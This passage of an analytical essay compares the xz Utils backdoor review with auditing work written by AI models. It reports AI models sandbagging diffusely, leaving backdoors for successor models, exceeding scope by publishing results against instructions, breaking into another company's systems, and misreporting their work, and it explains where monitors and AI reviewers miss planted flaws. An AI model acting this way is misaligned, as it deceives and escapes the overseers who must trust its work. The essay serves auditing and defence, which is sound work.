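The entry for 5.4.1 helps show where the fault came from, but it is weak evidence this early because Debian tends to treat a version as affected until somebody has checked that it is not. Collin built 5.4.1 in January 2023, so if the fault is really in that version, it cannot come from the last fourteen months of Tan's work, which include the whole backdoor. It could still come from Tan's 2022 commits.

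### One probable miss

At least one later repair probably does concern Tan's own work. Version 5.6.4, released in January 2025, fixed a group of options for choosing compression filters, which failed if the user put a space instead of an equals sign before the value. These are probably the options whose memory calculation Collin rewrote during the review because he found it so hard to read. If so, he examined this feature with unusual care and still missed a visible fault. The fault was harmless, and a reviewer looking for sabotage might easily overlook it.

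Less and less of Tan's code remains in xz Utils. In the review, Collin had defended a setting that stopped a memory checker from examining some of the checksum code. He rewrote that code in January 2025, which removed the setting. Replacing questionable code helps the program's users more than further argument about whether the old version was malicious.

The same release stopped xz from printing control characters in file names, which could send commands to a user's terminal. Tan had created nearly the same weakness in libarchive by removing a filter, but xz had apparently never had one. This is a good reason not to judge intent from the type of bug, since the libarchive change looked sinister because of who made it, while the xz flaw looked like a filter nobody had got round to adding.

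This also limits what the list of later bugs can prove. If a bug is older than Tan's first commit, Tan didn't introduce it. But if somebody found a memory error in one of Tan's commits, there might be no way to tell whether it was deliberate, and it could well get a CVE number and be fixed like any other bug. Nobody has reported a second backdoor, which means only that nobody has found one and recognised it.

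### What studies of the history add

Researchers have also studied the repository itself, but none set out to find a second planted flaw. Przymus and Durieux came closest by reading it commit by commit, but they were classifying the attacker's methods, so they would not have been looking for a subtle arithmetic error in a decoder. Nealon's count of unreviewed merges is a good way to find work that nobody else approved, but it cannot show whether that work was sound.

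An auditor might use patterns of behaviour, such as the unusual hours noted in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, to decide which commits to read first. Such patterns would not have helped much with Tan, whose malicious commits were mixed in with routine work on tests.

The backdoor was already known when all three studies began. A method that singles out Tan in hindsight may also single out hundreds of honest volunteers, and the only way to find out is to run it on projects with no known problems.

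### The kernel's re-review of University of Minnesota commits

In 2021 the Linux kernel project carried out a review much like Collin's, with far more people. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, had sent kernel developers patches meant to look like small fixes while introducing a vulnerability. They described the experiment in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021). They reasoned that the kernel contains many near-vulnerabilities that lack one condition, and that a patch can supply it while fixing something minor. A planted vulnerability that used the stray zero in liblzma would have worked this way.

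In April 2021 another member of the university sent patches that kernel developers found worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting the university's work and proposed reverting 190 of its earlier commits. He said that 68 more would need checking by hand. Maintainers soon objected to many of the reverts because they would have brought back bugs that the commits had fixed.

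The project then checked the commits individually. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, gave the results in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021):

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Sound | about 349 |
| Faulty and in need of repair | 39 |
| Faulty but already repaired | 25 |
| Obsolete | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
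| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

Roughly 15% of the commits were faulty when they were accepted into the kernel, although all of them had passed the usual review. Normal development had since corrected 25 of the 64 known faults, and the re-review found the other 39. The second look was therefore worthwhile, but nobody knows how many faults it missed.

As far as anyone could tell, the 39 were honest mistakes. If Tan's 500 or so patches had needed repair at the same rate, a reviewer would have found about 45 innocent faults. The reviewer would have been overwhelmed if they had treated every fault as evidence of sabotage, but might have missed a deliberate one after getting used to honest mistakes.

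The deliberately bad patches were not among the 435. The researchers had sent them from addresses with false names, so a search for the university's addresses would not have found them. According to the board, none of the faulty ones got into the kernel. One patch was accepted, but it turned out to be correct because its author had misunderstood the code. The board could be sure of all this only because the researchers told it which patches were theirs, which Tan has not done for xz.

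The kernel also had many more reviewers than xz, where Collin had to do nearly all of the reading alone. The kernel's proposed reverts went to the maintainers of each part of the code, who could each check a few short patches in an area they knew well. The whole process took about two weeks.

### How much a clean result proves

A review that finds no second plant lowers the chance that there is one, by an amount that depends on how good the review is. In the calculation, q is the chance of a second plant before the review, and s is the review's detection rate, the chance that it would find such a plant. The calculation assumes no false alarms, so a review of honest work always comes back clean.

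A clean result can then happen in two ways. Either there is no plant, which has probability 1 − q, or there is one and the review missed it, which has probability q(1 − s). Together these come to 1 − qs. The chance that a plant remains after a clean result is therefore

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

With a prior chance of 20% and a detection rate of 70%, this is 0.06 divided by 0.86, or about 7%. Other values give:

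| Chance before the review | Review finds 30% of plants | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 23.1% | 4.8% |

If a review that catches 30% of planted flaws finds nothing, the chance that the code contains one only falls from 20% to about 15%, which would hardly change anyone's decision about whether to keep it.

Nobody knows either number for xz. The prior chance of a second backdoor should not be very small, because Tan had sabotaged the check for the Landlock sandbox as well as planting the SSH backdoor. But Tan had also built a way to deliver new code through later test files, which made a second backdoor less necessary. A prior between 5% and 20% seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

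The detection rate is even harder to estimate, since nobody planted test faults in Tan's commits to see how many Collin would find. Experimenters have measured such rates for AI-written code, but for xz there are only hints. The old overflow in lzma_index_append and the overlooked option fault both suggest that 95% would be much too high. If the rate were 70%, the remaining chance would be between 1.6% and 7%.

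Some plants are also harder to find than others, which a single detection rate doesn't reflect. Suppose half of the plants Tan might have made are crude and the review finds 95% of those, while the other half are subtle and it finds 30%. The average detection rate is 62.5%, so a review that finds nothing lowers the chance of a plant from the same 20% to about 8.6%. But if a plant remains, the odds are 14 to 1 that it is subtle. Repeating the same review would therefore achieve much less than the first pass, and the effort would be better spent on a different method, such as fuzzing or rewriting the riskiest code.

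A second reviewer helps most if the two miss different things. Two independent reviews that each find 70% of planted faults would together find 91%, which reduces the chance that one remains from 7% to 2.2%. But reviewers who read the same commits in the same way will tend to miss the same faults. The bug hunters of 2025 and 2026 were probably closer to independent, because they tested the current program regardless of who had written each line. They found nothing of Tan's, which is mild additional evidence that the review was right. The evidence is only mild because an accidental overflow survived in the same library for over fifteen years.

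The assumption about false alarms matters less. If a review wrongly condemned honest work 20% of the time, a clean result would leave an 8.6% chance of a plant instead of 7%. A larger error would be to apply the formula to commits that the reviewer skipped. The detection rate for those commits is zero, so the review doesn't change the chance that they contain a plant.

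## How an AI contributor differs from Jia Tan, 2025 and 2026

Collin spent about two months going through Tan's commits, working mostly alone. A company that lost trust in its main AI model could not work that way, because the model might have written most of the company's code. But the company would have some advantages over Collin, who could not question Tan after the discovery or see how Tan had arrived at each change.

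### How much of the work AI models do

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. A Chinese news summary of the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), adds that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In May, Claude's share of new code had been about 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Other laboratories may differ. Much of Claude's code is probably routine, but an auditor could not skip it for that reason, since Tan disguised the backdoor as routine work.

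Research is harder to count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale, proposed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from no AI involvement in a task to full autonomy. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that, on this scale, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the share was under 1% in February and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

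The company based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and agents had done each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. AI models therefore produced much of the evidence about how much AI models do, and anyone auditing AI work would face the same problem throughout.

Most of this work comes from agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Neither ratio includes agents that run without an employee directing them (腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*).

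People cannot read everything their AI agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read all their agents' output.

### How laboratories record it

Besides the Git history, an AI laboratory can save the transcript of an agent's session, which includes the instructions, the commands the agent ran and usually some written reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all of the model's sessions from start to finish, including the reasoning. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists separate monitoring for proposed changes to its code and for sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent.

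Software does nearly all of the monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system examines finished sessions. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person, as IT之家 reports.

Those records give an auditor far more to work with than Collin had, but the auditor still has to know what to look for. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn until a week afterwards that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That is quicker than the five weeks it took to find the xz backdoor, but still slow for a company checking its own models.

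### The two cases compared

| Point | Jia Tan | An AI model | Does the xz experience hold? | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Several hundred commits | Perhaps most of a company's code | Fails | Harder |
| Number of authors | One main account and a few suspected helpers | Many copies working at once | Weakens | Harder |
| Later versions | None | May share the same fault | Fails | Harder |
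| Kinds of work | Mostly code, tests and documentation | Also experiments, data, evaluations and reviews | Weakens | Harder |
| Checking tools | Tan looked after the tests | The model may have helped build or train the checker | Holds | Harder |
| Outside readers | Anyone could read the code | Mostly the company's own staff | Weakens | Harder |
| Records | Public commits, but private chats | Saved transcripts | Weakens | Easier |
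| Questioning the author | Not possible | Auditors can question or re-run the model | Fails | Easier |
| Identity | Still unknown | Known to the company that ran the model | Fails | Easier |
| Reason for distrust | A working backdoor | Perhaps only failed tests | Weakens | Harder |

### Volume, and nothing to go back to

In April 2026 one Anthropic engineer used Claude to make more than 800 separate fixes for a persistent class of errors, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*. That is more than all of Tan's known patches, in every project, over two years. Claude Code makes 2.6 million public commits a week on GitHub (The Next Web), almost 6,000 times the 450 commits Tan authored in xz. Those commits are spread across many users' projects, so no single auditor would have to review them all, but a large company could easily have too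 many of its own to read.

Reading a random sample would not help much. If a model had planted eight bad changes, as many as the xz backdoor took, and an auditor read 1% of its work, the chance of missing all eight would be 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92%. Auditors can't go through a contributor's commits one by one at this scale, as Collin did, although that is the part of the xz response people would most like to copy. His shortcuts for checking large mechanical changes would still be useful. AI reviewers, which can read much faster than he could, would also help if the auditor had one they could trust.

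The other easy answer in 2024 was to go back to an older version. Julia could offer its users xz 5.2.5, which had no commits by Tan. A company in Anthropic's position has no equivalent, because code from before its AI model did most of the writing would be years behind and would probably not run its present systems. Joey Hess warned that an old enough xz would break Debian's installer, and the company would face that problem with nearly everything at once. The problem would get worse the longer the company waited, and Anthropic thinks a drastic further acceleration is "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

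Undoing a contributor's work can still be practical on a small scale. Collin removed the ifunc code because it wasn't worth keeping, and a company could likewise delete an experimental tool or rewrite a short program that protects something important.

### One model as many authors

Tan had limited hours and spent many of them on translations, tests and answering users. A company can run thousands of copies of one model on different projects, and if the model has a harmful tendency, every copy may have it. Tan split the xz backdoor between the repository and the tarball. Copies of a model could spread the parts of a plan much more widely, with each part in a change that looked harmless to its reviewer. The copies would need some coordination, or at least to have the same idea, so this is probably a smaller worry than the next one.

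A model could do slightly worse work than it is capable of, across hundreds of tasks, without planting malicious code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and lists it first among the risks in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, where it applies the term to safety research. A commit-by-commit review would probably approve nearly all of this work, because each piece would be acceptable. About 15% of the University of Minnesota commits that Linux kernel developers reviewed were faulty, apparently by accident. If a model deliberately raised its error rate by a few percentage points, the extra mistakes could be hard to tell from accidental ones like these, and an auditor would need to compare results over many tasks to notice them.

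Ordinary measures of quality might not raise suspicion either. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* describes a comparison between 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. People deleted or reverted the agents' code about as often as code written by humans. This is limited evidence in the model's favour, because the engineers chose when to adopt agents. We would also expect the same result if a model did mostly good work with a little sabotage, as Tan did.

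The names on commits would be even less reliable than they were in xz. An agent that works through an employee's account may leave the employee's name on a commit, and a second copy of the same model may then approve it. The history would show a separate author and reviewer, although the same model did both jobs. Nealon's method of counting merges that nobody else had reviewed would miss these merges.

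### Versions that share a fault

When a company withdraws an AI model, auditors have to ask whether its replacement has the same intentions, which nobody had to ask about Tan's successor. The same people usually trained both models in much the same way. For example, the newsletter ninzaverse reports that OpenAI broke one of its own safety rules for reasoning models when training at least seven released versions of GPT-5. This went on for months, and the company noticed only after somebody built an automatic check.

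Nothing suggests that those seven models sabotaged anything. But if a training mistake can pass unnoticed through seven releases, a harmful tendency might too. An auditor would then have to examine the versions before and after the one that was caught. The equivalent in the xz case would be having to audit several other maintainers closely related to Tan.

Using an earlier version as the reviewer is risky for the same reason, since models from the same family can be very similar. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as calling one of the two internal models in its August 2026 risk report broadly similar to two other Claude models. A reviewer from the same family may miss the same faults or, in the worst case, find them and not report them.

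METR's list of risks includes a model leaving backdoors in code to help a later misaligned model, or poisoning the data used to train one. The closest parallel in xz is the pair of hooks for later payloads. So an auditor has the same reason as in 2024 to ask what a change would allow later, as well as what it does now.

When versions of an AI model share a fault, once someone understands it in one version, auditors can test all the others for it. Learning how Tan worked revealed little about other strangers who contribute code.

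### Experiments, data and evaluations

Claude also helps run experiments, prepare training data, evaluate models and conduct safety audits, according to 金融界. Tan's non-code work was mostly documentation and translations, which Collin could check against the originals. A research result is different because people act on it. If a model ran a misleading experiment that led a company to drop a safety measure, deleting the experiment would not restore the measure. Someone would have to find out which decisions depended on the experiment.

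How hard it is to check an AI contributor's work depends a lot on the kind of result. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Staff later stopped using the model for a while because of its behaviour. This didn't affect the mathematical result, because anyone competent can check a proof without trusting its author. Training data is much harder to check. A few bad examples among millions may look harmless individually, and the only convincing test may be to train another model without them, which is expensive.

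An idea from the same model spread beyond OpenAI. The company had asked it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the model being trained changes at each step. It was told to report the result only within the company, but it submitted it to the contest's public repository. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, produced one of the six.

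The method seems sound, since the records depend on measured results. If it had contained a subtle flaw, though, closing the submission would have left that flaw in other people's code, just as deleting xz 5.6.1 from Debian would have left the backdoor in existing cloud images. Binarly could find copies of the xz backdoor by its unusual use of ifuncs, but an idea that someone has rewritten in their own code has no such pattern. This one was traceable only because everyone who reused it cited it.

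### Checking a model with tools it helped to build

Tan ran xz's automated tests and changed its settings on OSS-Fuzz. Anyone relying on those to check Tan's code would have been using tools that Tan had run or configured. Ubuntu had a similar worry when it rebuilt thousands of packages in a new environment. The same problem applies to an AI model, which can have influenced much more than Tan did. 腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic's agents write test cases, inspect code and maintain the systems that other software runs on. A model may also have prepared the training data for the model that now reviews its work.

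A company could use a checker that the distrusted model never influenced, just as Debian could use a version of xz from before Tan's contributions. The checker might be an old model, but old models are less capable and may miss clever sabotage, and by now their own training may have involved earlier AI work. A model from another company is probably better, though it still isn't fully independent. In the speedrun, Claude built on a discovery by OpenAI's model.

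AI review also misses bugs that nobody tried to hide. The Executive Brief reports that when Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over the changes behind past outages of its website, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs. Those bugs were accidental, so the figure isn't a detection rate for sabotage, which experimenters have measured separately. If the rate for sabotage were similar, a review that found no problems would do little to reduce suspicion.

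People outside the company could help less than they did in 2024. The xz code was public, so within a day of the disclosure strangers had found the full stop that disabled the Landlock sandbox. An AI laboratory's code and transcripts are mostly private, so its own staff would do most of the auditing, and they would have an interest in finding nothing wrong. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as its internal risk teams have. If the evaluators may publish what they find, this would be a real improvement on Collin's position as both the deceived party and the only reviewer.

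### What is easier with an AI

Collin often had to rely on his memory of private chats to explain why a commit looked the way it did. With saved transcripts, an auditor can see which files an agent read, what it tried first, and whether its final report matches what it did. Having the whole session would make it much easier to judge a commit whose message leaves out half of the change, like Tan's in libarchive.

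The written reasoning in a transcript is less reliable than the list of commands. According to thezvi, one problem disclosed in Anthropic's August report was that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot". A model whose score depends partly on what it writes while thinking can learn to write what scores well. The report also disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, so transcripts may be missing where an auditor would most want them. Even so, the commands in incomplete transcripts would have saved Collin a lot of guesswork.

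An auditor can also give the same model the same task again. If the model makes an odd choice once and never repeats it in fifty attempts, that choice deserves attention. OpenAI did something similar with the model from the speedrun, reconstructing situations in which it had misbehaved and rerunning them with new safeguards to test whether they would catch the misbehavior. OpenAI cautions that the model would not necessarily repeat its behavior, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. A harmless second run therefore does not show that the first was harmless. A plausible explanation from the model of what it was doing does not show this either, since Tan also gave plausible explanations.

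A company with complete logs knows which AI model it ran, on which task and for whom, so the contributor's identity is largely settled. In the xz case, people spent weeks in 2024 arguing about Jia Tan's time zone and whether Jigar Kumar and Hans Jansen were real. Outside contributions are harder to trace, because an open-source maintainer may not know that an AI wrote a patch, let alone which AI.

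### Losing trust without a caught act

Freund could show people a backdoor, but an AI developer may have to act on much less evidence. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to Reuters (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

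Nobody accused GPT-6.1 Astra of sabotage, but a model that misreports its work in a test may also have misreported it on a real task, so the reasons for not releasing it are also reasons to recheck any work it had already done. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether its staff had used the model for real work. It requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and Jain described the standard for release as extremely high, so a model could presumably be approved for internal use but not for release. Some models are never assessed for release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's newer internal model is for the company's own use and had not been through the full set of tests that precede a release.

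Neither Jain's remarks nor the news reports mention any re-examination of work by GPT-6.1 Astra. The closest precedent is in OpenAI's July post, which describes how the company suspended internal access to a model that staff had been using. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. These steps concerned the model's future behaviour, and OpenAI describes no review of the code or research that the model had produced before the suspension. The measures that Fortune reports after the Hugging Face break-in also concerned future runs, even though a specific act had been detected in that case. A laboratory could have re-examined a model's past work without announcing it, but these cases give other companies no public example to follow.

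The auditor also has fewer clues when the contributor hasn't been caught in a specific act. Once the xz backdoor was found, Collin and everyone else knew to look at test files, build scripts and anything related to ifuncs. A failed test is a less specific clue. Given GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, an auditor could reasonably start by comparing its reports on its own work with the logs, then check whether it had changed anything outside its assigned tasks.

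The Linux kernel maintainers' response to the University of Minnesota is a better model for auditing an AI contributor than the response to xz. The maintainers re-read the university's commits because they no longer trusted the institution, although they had not caught a deliberate fault in any of those commits. The review was worthwhile because it found honest mistakes.

A laboratory could not review a model's past work every time the model failed a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi. If that is normal, companies will have to decide in advance how serious a failure must be before they review past work, and which work to review. Re-reading every internal web page that GPT-6.1 Astra might have edited would make little sense. There would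 be a stronger case for re-reading any safety evaluation it had helped to write, because the company might be using that evaluation to approve the next model.

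## Tests of whether reviewers find sabotage in AI work, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting flaws in finished work and counting how many the reviewer finds. In 2025 and 2026 several groups did this for AI models that review code and research. A company with more AI-written work than people can read would have to give most of the reading to such a model.

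People rarely did more in these experiments than check the AI models' answers. Most of the planted flaws imitated ordinary mistakes, whereas Tan had spent two years learning how Collin worked. Detection rates against a capable saboteur would probably be lower than the ones below.

### Backdoors in code

Six months after the xz backdoor, security practitioners from industry met to discuss such attacks. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records their view that people still had to review commits because no automated method could reliably identify malicious ones. One participant compared the task to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

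*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that can detect some kinds of backdoor. Lily runs a changed program on many varied inputs for ten minutes and records its system calls. It raises an alarm if an input causes behaviour that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not show. On average, it detected 90% of 13 backdoored commits and 83% of 50 backdoored releases. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of 432 safe commits and 4.3% of 50 safe releases.

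At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, a company that checked 100,000 honest commits would have to review about 200 by hand, which is manageable. But Lily compares each version with an earlier one, so it cannot find a backdoor that is already in both. If the company has an older version that the auditor trusts, the auditor could start there and run Lily on each later commit in order. Kokkonis and colleagues name three past attacks that Lily would probably have stopped, and xz is not among them. The xz backdoor stayed inactive outside sshd, so tests of the compression programs alone would probably not have triggered it.

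Compiled programs are harder to inspect than source code because they lack most of its names and structure. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in several open-source network programs and gave AI agents only the compiled versions, along with standard analysis tools. The researchers thought a skilled person could find these backdoors fairly easily. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. On clean programs, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time.

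The false alarm rate varied a lot between models. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports results for 26 models on 33 tasks. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. If that model found no backdoor, the formula used for xz would lower a 20% chance of a backdoor to about 12%.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test on xz itself. The researchers compiled the backdoored 5.6.0 and Collin's clean 5.4.7, and had AI models summarise the differences across 79 functions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both ranked the malicious functions among the five most suspicious. GPT-5 then classified the new version as malicious, but GPT-5 mini, working from its own summary, classified it as harmless. Comparing a suspect build with a trusted one narrows the search. However, GPT-5 came out more than a year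 after the xz affair and its training data probably covered the backdoor, so the test is weak evidence of how it would do on an unknown one.

### Errors planted in research

Research can mislead people without containing malicious code. Three studies tested whether AI reviewers notice errors planted in real papers. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors that undermined a paper's main claims and allowed each reviewer ten guesses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) altered or deleted passages. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used errors that ranged from subtle to blatant, and also gave the reviewers copies without the planted errors.

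| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Best reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | Peer-reviewed papers | 713 | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

Skepthical is Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which combines several AI models with programs that check mathematics and numbers. The tests used different errors, so the table does not show how much reviewers improved in a year.

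Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. A person would have to read about seven comments for each planted error found. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right, because the original papers had faults too. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems.

Every system missed seven of Litvak's errors, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no reviewer asked about it. Code auditors have an advantage because Git shows deleted lines. But if an AI model never ran a control experiment, there is no deleted line to find.

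Detailed instructions and tools also helped. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the astrophysics errors when a one-sentence prompt asked for a referee's report, and 53.3% with detailed instructions. When it could also run code and fetch papers, it found 61.0%. The gain was largest for errors that a calculation could confirm.

Ordinary programs do some of this checking better than AI models. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) falsified correct scientific results in two ways. In 49 cases the report, the results file and the log disagreed, and a program that traced every number to its source caught all of them. In the other 25 the same false number appeared everywhere, so the program caught none. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 23 of these, usually by working out the answer from the code.

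Dong also tested tables of scientific data. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, because finding those faults means comparing many rows. Each table had only 120 rows, so a model that just reads the data would probably do worse on a real training set.

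*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a similar result for programs that predict what will happen to patients. An AI model that could only send queries to these programs found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 programs. All three failures were on the same program. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

Planted errors may differ from the ones AI agents make on their own. In *ReproBridge* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning results, and AI auditors looked for invalid work behind numbers that matched. Two people checked 818 of the outcomes. By their judgement, OpenAI's Codex caught 79.5% of the invalid ones and Anthropic's Claude caught 61.5%. About 11% of Codex's rejections and 14% of Claude's were mistaken. These rates are in the same range as those for planted errors, which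 is mildly reassuring.

Apparent false alarms need checking as well. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 12 of Dong's 74 clean results. Dong had AI check all 12 objections, and it judged eight of them correct because the results contained unintended mistakes. Anyone who tests an auditor on a company's "clean" code should expect that code to contain unintended mistakes too.

### Flaws that reviewers saw and excused

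AI reviewers sometimes find the flaw but decide it does not matter. In one of Grabowski and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that let an outsider run commands on the machine. It assumed this was a normal feature of the program and did not check where the commands came from.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment plans from well-regarded machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one serious flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. AI models then had to pick the sounder plan in each of 1,858 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and the older Opus 4.6 about 43%. Grabowski and colleagues' results for Opus 4.6 may therefore be well below what newer models can do.

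The models often pointed out the flaw but accepted the plan anyway, because it followed common practice or described its procedure in more detail. People do this too, as when Fedora's packagers saw the memory errors that the xz backdoor caused and accepted Tan's explanation of them.

An auditor normally has no sound copy to compare with, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each plan alone. Opus 5 rated the sound plan above its flawed copy 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a poor result for screening past research with a model, but the test was deliberately hard because the researchers had removed pairs that some models solved easily. They also estimate, from a human check of a sample, that about 14% of the pairs have no clear flaw.

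### Why finding bugs is a different task

AI models had become very good at finding accidental bugs by late 2026. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write in *MobileCybench* (2026) that AI agents report vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them. The researchers came across 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running a test on 13 Android apps, and maintainers have confirmed most of them. An AI agent also found the old overflow in liblzma that Collin had missed.

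A bug hunter succeeds by finding any real bug, and nobody counts the ones they miss. In an audit, the misses matter most, because the auditor has to decide whether the rest of the work is safe to keep.

Accidental vulnerabilities are also easier to confirm than sabotage. A bug hunter can often confirm one by making the program crash or leak data it should protect. A backdoor does what its author intended, and a misleading experiment may run without any errors, so the auditor has to know what the work was supposed to do and notice that it does something else.

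Dong tested AI reviewers on general-purpose code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and Dong kept those that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found 10.7% of these faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but over those eight readings it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra found 32.7% of the faulty programs in four readings and flagged 10.7% of the correct ones.

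The reviewers behind these poor figures often had no way to know the right answer. The first three sets of reviewers all missed the same 57 faulty programs, and two AI raters judged that the instructions for 44 of them did not specify what the hidden tests expected. A detection rate for accidental bugs can therefore depend as much on how vague the instructions are as on the reviewer's skill, so we can't simply apply it to sabotage.

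The auditor may also need to judge intent, which someone looking only for bugs can ignore. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025), a record of a government practitioners' meeting, reports that participants found it hard to identify malicious intent in a commit. One wanted to make it harder for malicious commits to pass as errors. Collin could correct Tan's 20-byte limit without deciding whether it was deliberate, but a company that finds a similar fault in a model's work has to decide how much more of that work to re-read.

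### Knowing what to look for

Collin started his review with a large advantage over the AI models in most of these tests, because he already knew of one backdoor and roughly how it worked.

Ebadian and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps on 896 of their harder pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one of the two plans contained a flaw, and improved most when also told the type of flaw. This helps explain why strangers found the full stop in the Landlock check so soon after Freund's warning. The experiment does not show how a hint affects the search for other types of flaw, and a second backdoor in xz could have been different in kind from the first.

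A warning can also make a reviewer raise more false alarms. Dong added one sentence to the reviewer's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The reviewer then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs in one reading, up from 10, but it probably flagged more correct ones as well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers told eight models who had written some code, or that an earlier analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable. This mostly changed how readily the models raised an alarm and did little to help them tell safe code from vulnerable code. An auditor who tells a model that a saboteur wrote the code may therefore get more alarms without getting a better review.

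The author's explanations can mislead a reviewer too. *Trusting the Tool* cites work that found it more effective to remove comments the reviewer could not verify than to tell the reviewer to distrust them. Tan's commit messages were full of plausible explanations, so it makes sense for at least one reviewer to read the code without them.

### What laboratories have tested

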